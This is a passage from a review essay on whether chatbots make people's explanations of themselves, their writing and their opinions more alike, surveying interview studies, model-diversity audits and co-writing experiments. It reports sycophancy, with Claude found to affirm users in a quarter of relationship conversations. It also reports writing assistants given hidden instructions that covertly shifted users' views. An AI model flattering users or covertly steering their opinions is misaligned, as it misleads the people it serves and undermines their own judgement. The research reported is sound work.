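Interviewers can ask people what a conversation meant to them, which a log can't record. But the interview studies have no earlier accounts to compare with what people say now, and no matched group of people who reflected without AI. The surveys didn't collect people's explanations of themselves, and the logs don't show what users later believed. So none of this evidence can show whether users' accounts of themselves have become more alike.

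In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read versions of their own accounts that an AI had rewritten using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which a person looks for a less distressing way to interpret a situation. Some said the new version made their thoughts more concrete or let them see what had caused their problems, especially when their original account was rambling.

Many also felt the text no longer sounded like them, and one described it as feedback from a more positive "inspired self". People who see the new version as someone else's may be less likely to adopt it, though they might want to become the person it describes.

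For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 British adults who had diagnoses such as depression or anxiety and used chatbots for support. Sixteen used them at least once a day, and 18 used ChatGPT. Several valued being able to say things without being judged. One man had held back information from his therapist but felt free to share it with ChatGPT. He also talked to it daily while his father was being treated for cancer, because he didn't want to burden his father with his worries.

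One man said the chatbot "dissects my thoughts and makes me understand them". Others liked being able to type at their own pace until they found the right words. Purohit and Heuer warn that people who already overthink may become more entangled in their thoughts if they can analyse them endlessly.

Some participants thought the chatbot adapted its manner to them. One said that "it just models itself based on you", and another would reject advice that didn't suit him and ask for more. In the population model, *r* represents this kind of tailoring. Purohit and Heuer doubt that giving users such control always helps, since a person in distress may not know which direction is good for them.

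Participants still wanted to talk to a person in a crisis or when a problem involved complicated relationships, and some worried about privacy. A woman who had seen a therapist said that talking to AI felt superficial, because a therapist learns more about a client over time and connects what they learn. People like her have to weigh a chatbot's explanation against one that developed over many sessions.

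*Encountering Generative AI* (Kvietkute and Ness, 2025) reports the interviews most relevant to the hypothesis. The interviewees were 16 people in Norway, aged 20 to 25, recruited with posters at a university. All of them regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or emotional matters, so the study can't show how common this is among young Norwegians. One had pasted in a 5,000-word life story and asked whether the patterns in it made sense. Another had asked, "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?"

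They described ChatGPT as informal and easy to confide in, and some said it had shown them patterns they had missed. But one said that it "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there", and another thought it offered nothing truly new, only a different way of looking at things. Some worried that they were getting used to asking it instead of thinking, and a few sometimes simply did what it said.

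Their questions often contained much of an explanation. The person who asked about "unavailable partners" had already found a pattern and a name for it. Someone else asked whether a childhood experience could explain how they reacted now, so they had considered childhood as a cause before ChatGPT replied. They may have got that idea from a friend, a book or a video. If ChatGPT agreed, it would have strengthened an explanation they already had.

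## How alike the models' answers are

ChatGPT's answers to the Norwegian interviewees depended partly on how they asked and partly on the model. Researchers can isolate the model's effect by testing models without users.

### Why answers converge

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. Sourati and colleagues point out that this text over-represents English speakers, rich countries and better-off people, so the models' answers lean towards those groups' norms. The text also contains decades of self-help books, advice columns and posts about trauma. Its descriptions of people who pull away from partners probably mention "avoidant attachment" far more often than night shifts.

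Later tuning on people's judgements can make a chatbot follow this tendency almost every time. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate an answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. In an invented example, 40 per cent of raters like "fear of closeness" best as an explanation for pulling away, 30 per cent like "grief" and 30 per cent like "tiredness". A chatbot that matched the raters' preferences would offer fear 40 per cent of the time, but one trained only for the highest average score would offer it every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so real chatbots fall between these two cases. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which variety fell after this kind of training.

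Reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots, may favour some answers over others that people find about equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. The reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people found about equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to give one good answer more often than others that people like as much.

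It is less clear why models from different companies resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources, or that one model's training data may include text written by another. They can't test either idea, because the companies keep their training details private.

### One model repeating itself, and several models agreeing

For their main test, Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each question 50 times. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models gave the same motto, word for word, when asked for one for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

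Most chatbot users use ChatGPT, so how much a single model repeats itself matters more for this hypothesis than how similar different models are. Similarity between models affects whether people would get more varied answers if different people used different chatbots. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different companies proposed similar ideas, mostly digital and technological ones, even after prompts meant to make them more creative.

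Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of about 0.7, with between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scoring above 0.8. Pairs in the original test scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

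Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. In 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent of answers mentioned a river. At that rate, two people who each asked once would both get a river about 65 per cent of the time.

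Time, though, was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of poets might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Each model's answers are also somewhat distinctive. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about 8 of the 25 models, on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

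### Comparisons with people and with web search

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to twenty words, each the first that comes to mind after the previous one. The third asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they used seven models, one from each developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer wouldn't make the answers look more alike. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means identical.

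| Test | Models | People | How much lower for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 38% |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 36% |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 19% |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 17% |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they tended to resemble one another more than people's answers did. Phrasing accounts for part of this difference, which shrinks by about half when Wenger and Kenett count only one-word answers (last row). Five models from the same developer gave answers about as varied as those of models from different developers.

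These models date from 2024, and the tasks reward unusual answers. Someone who asks why their marriage is failing wants a likely explanation, and a group of friends would probably agree more about that than about uses for a fork. The gap between models and people could therefore be smaller for personal questions. It could also be larger, because friends know different things about the marriage.

Many people used to type such questions into a search engine. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) compares 27 models with Google on 155 topics. The researchers asked about each topic in 200 ways, based on real users' questions, and collected about 70 million separate claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, gave at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google. The 200 wordings make this a better guide to ordinary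 use than fifty repeats of a single prompt. But the topics were public ones, such as nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and marriage in general, not a user's own marriage. Search results also offer more variety than most people take from them, since many read only the first article or two.

### What happens when a model rewrites a life story

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from oral histories, Reddit posts and other first-person accounts. Each model rewrote each story three times: once to improve it, once to improve it while keeping the author's voice, and once with only the instruction to rewrite it. He compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

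When asked to "improve" or "rewrite" stories, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Asking them to keep the author's voice reversed the direction of two markers for GPT-5.4 and Claude. On average, "improved" stories had 31 per cent fewer contractions, 9 per cent fewer first-person pronouns and 67 per cent more commas than the originals. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent.

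Claude's rewrites varied less than the original stories on 78 per cent of 58 style features, and the stories' average distance from their common centre fell by 9 per cent. This is better evidence of convergence than texts changing in the same direction, because if every story lost a tenth of its "I"s, the stories would still differ almost as much as before. Contractions became rarer in the oral histories and slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal, so the two kinds of story became more alike in this respect.

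Van Nuenen also had a program try to match each "improved" story to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance. How much of the writer's style survives therefore depends considerably on the model.

Five other markers deal with how narrators relate to what happened to them. The table gives the changes under the "improve" prompt, in standard deviations.

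| What the story contains | Change |
|---|---|
| Clauses about doing or perceiving something | −0.31 |
| The same in the first person, such as "I walked" | −0.29 |
| Looking back, such as "I now realize" | +0.49 |
| Causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 |
| Abstract nouns, such as "situation" | +0.58 |

The changes are small to medium, but the last two affect a story's explanations. If the widow from the first section wrote, "I ended it because he left his shoes where my husband's used to be," a rewrite in this style might read, "Looking back, I now realize that I was not ready for that kind of closeness." The rewrite replaces a cause specific to her with one that the night worker, the man whose father drank, and most people who have ever left someone could also give.

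Something similar happens in a real story that van Nuenen gives as an example. The narrator had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, and explained that they love keeping everyone around them happy. In Claude's version, the narrator had a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing well. The two reasons are close, but Claude's presents something the narrator enjoys as something they can't help.

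The rewrites stayed close in meaning to their originals. On a standard measure, their average similarity was 0.84 to 0.90 depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed form, which is fair for most of the content. But the measure covers a whole story at once, so a rewrite could keep the boyfriend, the phone call and the tears, change only the reason for the break-up, and still score very high. Nobody compared the reasons in the originals with those in the rewrites, and the study doesn't show whether the stance markers varied less between stories after rewriting.

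### Which explanations models offer

A story that someone gives a chatbot to rewrite usually contains some explanation already, but a chatbot asked why someone feels as they do has to supply one. No published audit appears to have counted how often models attribute personal problems to trauma, attachment, distorted thinking or a diagnosis, though a few studies from 2026 come close.

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm gay", "I'm an immigrant", "I'm Christian" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of posts by people in distress, many of whom were suicidal. The rest of each post was unchanged and didn't mention that identity. Several of the six models tested more often blamed the distress on hardship connected with the identity when the writer belonged to a marginalized group. The replies were otherwise kind, but a gay man who wrote about his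 job might be told how hard it is to live with prejudice.

A model that does this tailors its answers to a category instead of a person. Gay users with quite different troubles would get similar explanations, while straight users with the same troubles would get other ones. Answers would become more alike within each group and differ more between groups. The result also supports Osler's worry about users from marginalized communities. Goel and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect.

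The models' answers agree much more about treatment. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for recommendations in 19 invented cases and collected 35,055 answers. For borderline personality disorder, 98.5 per cent of the relevant answers recommended dialectical behaviour therapy, and for generalized anxiety, 92.5 per cent recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. All 41 models recommended both. A therapy usually comes with an explanation of the problem. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, teaches people that their ways of thinking keep their anxiety going. But the models may agree because clinical guidelines do, and more varied recommendations would probably not help patients.

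Flathers and colleagues also found that the models' answers depended on who seemed to be asking. They wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the patient. When asked an open question about binge eating, the models mentioned the only drug approved for it in the United States in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians and 18 per cent of answers to patients. The models were also fairly careful about ordinary grief. In the case of a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, 246 answers mentioned a therapy for complicated grief, and 211 of those said that it wasn't needed now or would be needed only if the grief persisted.

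*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared relationship advice from four small, cheap models with the top-voted human comments on 11,565 Reddit posts. The models used therapeutic language for almost any kind of problem, and its frequency varied less than half as much from topic to topic as it did in the human comments (0.39 against 0.99). The commenters wrote about five times as much about what to do as about how the poster must feel, while the models wrote about four times as much about the poster's feelings as about what to do. Two users with very different problems may therefore get answers that sound much the same.

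Yet the models often identified different problems in the same post. When the four models sorted the posts into 70 categories, all four chose the same one for only 17.8 per cent of posts. In one post, a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted she spend every weekend with his family. One model filed it under violated boundaries, and the others under unequal effort, family disapproval and family conflict. Some disagreement is likely with 70 overlapping categories, and the models agreed far more often than they would have by choosing at random. Still, this is the best evidence that different models can interpret the same situation differently, and it weighs against a strong version of link 2 for people who use different models.

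The forum is also an unusual sample of human advice. Its voters reward firm verdicts, and van Nuenen describes a strong tendency to tell people to leave. Someone who switched from Reddit to a chatbot might exchange one set of stock answers for another.

A study with clinicians suggests why a model might give a stock answer. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, wrote 21 short conversations in which a client becomes annoyed with a mental health chatbot or withdraws from it. They asked three models and 22 mental health experts what had gone wrong and how they would respond. The models relied on explicit wording in single messages, while the experts considered the whole conversation and accepted that some of it was ambiguous. The experts tended to ask open questions, and the models tended to give scripted, directive replies early on. A model that responds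 to one message without asking questions learns less about the particular client and has to fill the gaps with whatever is typical.

There is little evidence on whether models explain problems differently to people from different cultures. Research reviewed by Sourati and colleagues found that models lean towards Western assumptions by default. Naming a culture or writing in its language can shift the answers, but often only towards the group's average view, and sometimes towards an outsider's stereotype of the group. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) examines how models express the symptoms of depression across cultures, not how they explain its causes.

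### What ties an answer to its user

Most of these tests sent a model a single message in a new conversation, which removes much of what could make answers differ. A real user may have spent weeks telling a chatbot about the husband, the hospital and the two relationships since. If the chatbot stores this, it can rely more on her own story and less on a typical one. But memory could also make answers more alike, because a chatbot that has stored "avoidant attachment" as a fact about her may bring it up whenever she mentions a man.

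Answers tailored to each person can still give the same explanation. The chatbot might mention the widow's husband in one reply, the other woman's night shifts in another and the man's father in a third, yet tell all three people that they avoid closeness to protect themselves.

Sycophancy makes a model's answers depend more on the user, because the model adopts the user's own explanation. Van Nuenen cites research in which models tended to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If two partners separately describe the same quarrel, a model may tell each of them that they were right, so they keep their different versions of it. The two versions would still be similar, since each would describe a reasonable person with a difficult partner. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations, which suggests that this happens often, but in a minority of cases.

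The population model gives a rough estimate of how much tailoring could offset the loss of variety. Wenger and Kenett's distances behave like variances, so on the test of unusual uses the models' answers had about 62 per cent of the human variance (0.459 / 0.738), compared with the 20 per cent assumed in the earlier example. With the same weight of 0.3, users' variance would fall from 1 to 0.55 if the answers were uncorrelated with their own views, and to 0.81 if the correlation were 0.8. In the earlier example, it fell to 0.51 and 0.66. Tailoring therefore preserves much more variety when the model's answers vary widely. The 62 per cent comes from different models doing a creative task, so the figure for one chatbot explaining many people's lives could be quite different.

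An audit could directly measure how varied a chatbot's explanations are and how far they repeat what the user already believes. Researchers would collect several hundred accounts of the same problem, each with the writer's own idea of its cause, and remove that idea from half of them. They would then ask a chatbot to explain the problem in each account and have people categorize the causes it gave. The spread of those causes would measure variety, and comparing the two halves would measure repetition. The accounts without the writer's idea would also show which causes the chatbot suggests on its own.

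## Whether people who write with AI write more alike

Even if models give everyone similar answers, people can ignore those answers, argue with them or reword them. To study the effect on the finished text, researchers have randomly assigned some people to write with a model and others to write without one. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' texts is good evidence that the model caused it.

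### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with and without AI. On average, what people made with AI was more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant. It remained across different analyses, and publication bias didn't explain it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a text written with AI would score higher than one written without it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

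*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that convergence was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. People may rely more on suggestions when they need something that works. The researchers found no strong evidence of differences among the other three types of task: open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip; writing; and visual art. Asking why you pull away from partners is more like improving public transport than listing uses for a paperclip, because the answer has to fit the facts. Self-explanation may therefore be one of the more affected tasks, but this is a guess, because the meta-analysis covered creative work.

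De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example narrows what a person thinks of next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, cautions that fixation happens within one person while diversity is lost across many people's work, and that the evidence doesn't establish a single mechanism linking the two. People could also produce similar texts just by pasting in similar suggestions.

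### Two early experiments

The experiment by Padmakumar and He supports the pasting explanation. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. Each writer wrote without AI, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, answering a different question each time. With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject.

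Writers accepted around 70 per cent of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT, the tuned model, made the essays significantly more alike. The five suggestions it offered at any point were also more similar to one another, with a mean similarity score of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. The phrase "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the 100 essays written with InstructGPT.

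Essays written with InstructGPT also made less varied points. When the researchers grouped similar points, 74 per cent of the points in these essays were distinct at one setting of the method, compared with 79 per cent in the unaided essays. The added similarity came mainly from the model's text, not from what people typed. But the researchers could fairly compare the points people typed themselves only between the two AI conditions, so the evidence that people's ideas were unaffected is weaker than the evidence about their phrasing. The researchers also studied single sessions, and say repeated use might have different effects.

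Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied fiction instead of argument. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Their ratings of "usefulness" roughly measured how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book.

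| Compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Rated usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

The rises in similarity are small in absolute terms but equal to 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the 8.1-point range covered by the unaided stories. Being able to ask for more ideas did little to restore variety. Writers in the last group asked for only two or three on average, and their stories resembled the first idea they got about as much as stories in the one-idea group resembled theirs.

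Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most from using AI. When they could get up to five ideas from it, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the stories as a whole become less varied. If chatbots' explanations of people's lives have the same effect, people will have good reason to keep asking for them even if everyone's explanations become more alike.

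### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tried to find out whether AI suggestions make Indians write more like Americans or Americans write more like Indians. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own countries all their lives. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time as they typed.

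The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. To see which group had moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with AI suggestions with unaided texts from the other country. Indians with AI moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided Americans, and Americans with AI moved 0.12 closer to unaided Indians, so the Indians seem to have moved further.

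The gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is not very reliable, because the statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people. The self-concept experiment by Li and colleagues has the same problem. A second test, in which the researchers trained a program to guess a writer's country, is more convincing. The program's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when people had AI suggestions, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent for the emails alone. People didn't have to name foods or festivals in the emails that could reveal their country, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the Indian participants' grammatical errors didn't fall significantly.

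People mostly still chose their own subjects when they wrote with AI. The model's first suggestion for a public figure was almost always a Westerner, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the person it first suggested. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but nearly the same share of Indians chose Christmas with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24). Three Indians wrote about sushi with AI and none did without it, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

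Their descriptions of the subject changed more. One person writing alone about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", a phrase that would suit Christmas equally well. This resembles van Nuenen's rewritten life stories, in which the events remained but the narrator's account of them became more general.

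This is closer to self-narrative than an essay on risky sports, because people were describing their own celebrations. But the researchers didn't later ask anyone to describe, without AI, what Diwali meant to them.

### Who supplies the idea, and who supplies the reason

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 644 people that also used personal material. Participants recalled things such as their most boring class or the messiest room they had lived in, then completed the sentences "It feels like ___. This is because ___." One group worked alone. Another first saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o. A third had to think of their own metaphor before the model offered five possible explanations for it.

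The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the others on the same topic, leaving out the explanations.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Others | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the model suggested them, but stayed about as varied when people had to invent their own. Without AI, people whose first language wasn't English produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers did. This difference was too small to detect when the model suggested metaphors, but the experiment couldn't show that AI reduced variety more among non-native speakers than among native speakers.

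When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, both AI groups' answers were more alike than those of people writing alone. They conclude that AI help with an explanation leaves ideas diverse and makes only the style converge. This may be too optimistic, since the model had suggested what to put after "because". The reasons could have converged along with the wording, and the measure can't separate the two. The reasons matter more than the metaphors to how people explain themselves. For example, a man who came up with the idea of his messy room as a shipwreck himself, but accepted a stock reason for feeling that way, would still have borrowed an explanation.

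The instructions a person gives the model can also matter. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college three times, once simply to improve the essay, once to strengthen its argument and add counterarguments, and once to rewrite it in the model's own way. The essays became far more alike in how their parts connected, losing 70 to 78 per cent of their variance on that measure, but more varied in how many perspectives they considered. Their depth of argument became more varied when the instructions were specific and less varied when they were not.

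Despite the title, no student used AI in this study. One model revised existing essays, and another, GPT-5, scored them. Inoshita and colleagues can therefore show how a given instruction changes a set of texts, but not what students would do with the results. Students would give different instructions and reject some of the changes, which would probably leave more variety than the study found. The result still suggests that someone who asks a chatbot to "improve" an account of a break-up may get something more standard than someone who asks what the account leaves out.

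### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found an effect in the opposite direction. In the experiment, 844 volunteers from 48 countries ranked some example ideas, then suggested their own creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. In the comparison condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the others, a few or many came from ChatGPT and were sometimes labelled as such. Each new idea then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

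Ideas were more varied when many of the examples came from ChatGPT. The effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means one condition always scores higher. With only a few ChatGPT examples, the effect was much smaller or absent. The ideas were no more creative in any condition.

The reason seems to be that people who saw only one another's ideas gradually became more alike, as each person picked up something from the few before them. This didn't happen in the chains with many ChatGPT ideas, and Ashkinaze and colleagues think the outside ideas kept interrupting the process. They suggest their result may differ from those of other experiments because participants saw the ideas in passing, without having a conversation with ChatGPT or asking it for help.

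So the result depends on what AI replaces. The studies in the meta-analysis compared people who had AI with people working alone. For someone who has already taken an explanation of themselves from friends or TikTok, a chatbot could add variety, at least until most of their friends get the same answer from it.

Studies of published writing also give mixed results. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small fall in diversity in real-world studies, such as comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread, but they had few such studies. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had widened, with one measure of word variety rising by 18.9 per cent. Sentence length varied as much as before. The study suggests that researchers use AI unevenly and edit its output, so their papers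 needn't become as uniform as text written by a model alone.

However, people can use a wider vocabulary and still write more alike. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants used a wider range of words in each text with AI, which brought them level with the Americans, but texts became more alike both within and between the two countries.

### What remains when the AI is gone

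Most of these experiments end when people hand in their text, so they can show that access to a model changed what people wrote, but not that it changed how they think. Testing that requires having people write again without help, and very few studies have included this step.

The longest study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), followed 61 students for a week, with a follow-up on day 30. Every day that week, the students listed creative uses for an object and proposed a solution to a product design problem. Half had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and nobody had it on days 1 and 7. At the follow-up, everyone listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The table gives the average similarity of the listed uses. Only comparisons across a row are meaningful, because the object changed from day to day.

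| Day | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | 0.374 | 0.506 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

While they had ChatGPT, students also produced ideas that raters judged more novel and useful. That advantage had mostly disappeared by day 7, but a month later their ideas were still more alike than the other group's.

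For this kind of score, 1 minus the average similarity measures variance, so we can compare the results with the population model. Access to ChatGPT reduced the variance by about 21 per cent (from 0.626 to 0.494). On day 30 the ChatGPT group's variance was about 9 per cent lower (0.61 against 0.67). In the model, if everyone received the same account, these reductions would correspond to weights of about 0.11 and 0.05. Both are well below the 0.3 in the earlier example and close to the 0.07 estimated from the hero's journey experiments.

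The persistence could also be a fluke. Each group had only about 30 students, and the day 30 result comes from one object. The gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7, though the effect should fade over time, and Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the students had kept using ChatGPT in between. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that similarity outlasts the use of AI, but they call this evidence preliminary.

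In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger but much shorter test. They asked 460 people to think of uses for three objects, one at a time. One group got no help, one saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and one saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

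Neither ready-made ideas nor strategies made the groups' ideas more alike while people had that help. People who had seen ready-made ideas often seemed to prefer their own, and their later ideas were about as varied as those of people who had received no help. But people who had seen the strategies later produced ideas that were more alike and less original.

An explanatory template is more like a strategy than a ready-made idea, because people can reuse it. Someone who has learned to trace one break-up to "avoidant attachment" can explain the next one the same way, or a friendship or a job, without asking the chatbot again. A suggested use for a shoe, by contrast, is little help in finding a use for a bottle. If the finding by Kumar and colleagues carries over to how people explain their lives, a chatbot's method of explaining is the part of its answer most likely to spread.

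But the researchers had told GPT-4o to base its strategies on SCAMPER, an existing brainstorming technique. No group got the same strategies from a person or a book, so the strategies might have made people's ideas just as similar without AI.

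## Whether people take over a chatbot's opinions, advice and accounts of themselves

People can accept a sentence that a model suggests without believing it. To find out whether their beliefs change too, researchers have asked people for their views after they wrote with AI. Most of these experiments are about public issues, because opinions on them are much easier to measure than a person's understanding of their own childhood.

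### Opinions on public questions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for about half of these people and criticize it for the rest.

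People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and their opinions differed in a survey afterwards. In that survey, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

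Most people did not notice the assistant's slant. Even when it contradicted their own view, only about 30 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt bound by their answers. The assistant seems to have slightly shifted even these recalled opinions. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make it hard for them to notice that they had changed their mind.

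Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those whose autocomplete suggestions favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group. About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

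In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the comparison group didn't move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

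The gap of several weeks came before the writing session. According to Dolan, the researchers measured only short-term effects, so it isn't known whether the new opinions lasted.

Williams-Ceci suggests several possible reasons for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people use such suggestions, reports that writers put them into their own tone and connect them with their own experiences, so the AI's framing becomes part of their reasoning. The study can't establish that this changes opinions. If it does, people may absorb explanations of themselves especially easily, because everyone has plenty of experiences to connect with them. The man whose father drank, for example, could quickly find five memories that fit "avoidant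 attachment".

### When a shift in opinion becomes convergence

Opinions can converge on one view only if many people encounter the same slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that large numbers of people using one biased model could shift a whole population's position. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants were biased in opposite directions, and their users' average opinions ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

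Even a shared slant needn't make people more alike. If everyone moved towards it by the same amount, their differences would stay the same. The differences shrink only if the people who start furthest away move most, as in the population model, where each person moves a fixed share of the way towards the chatbot's view.

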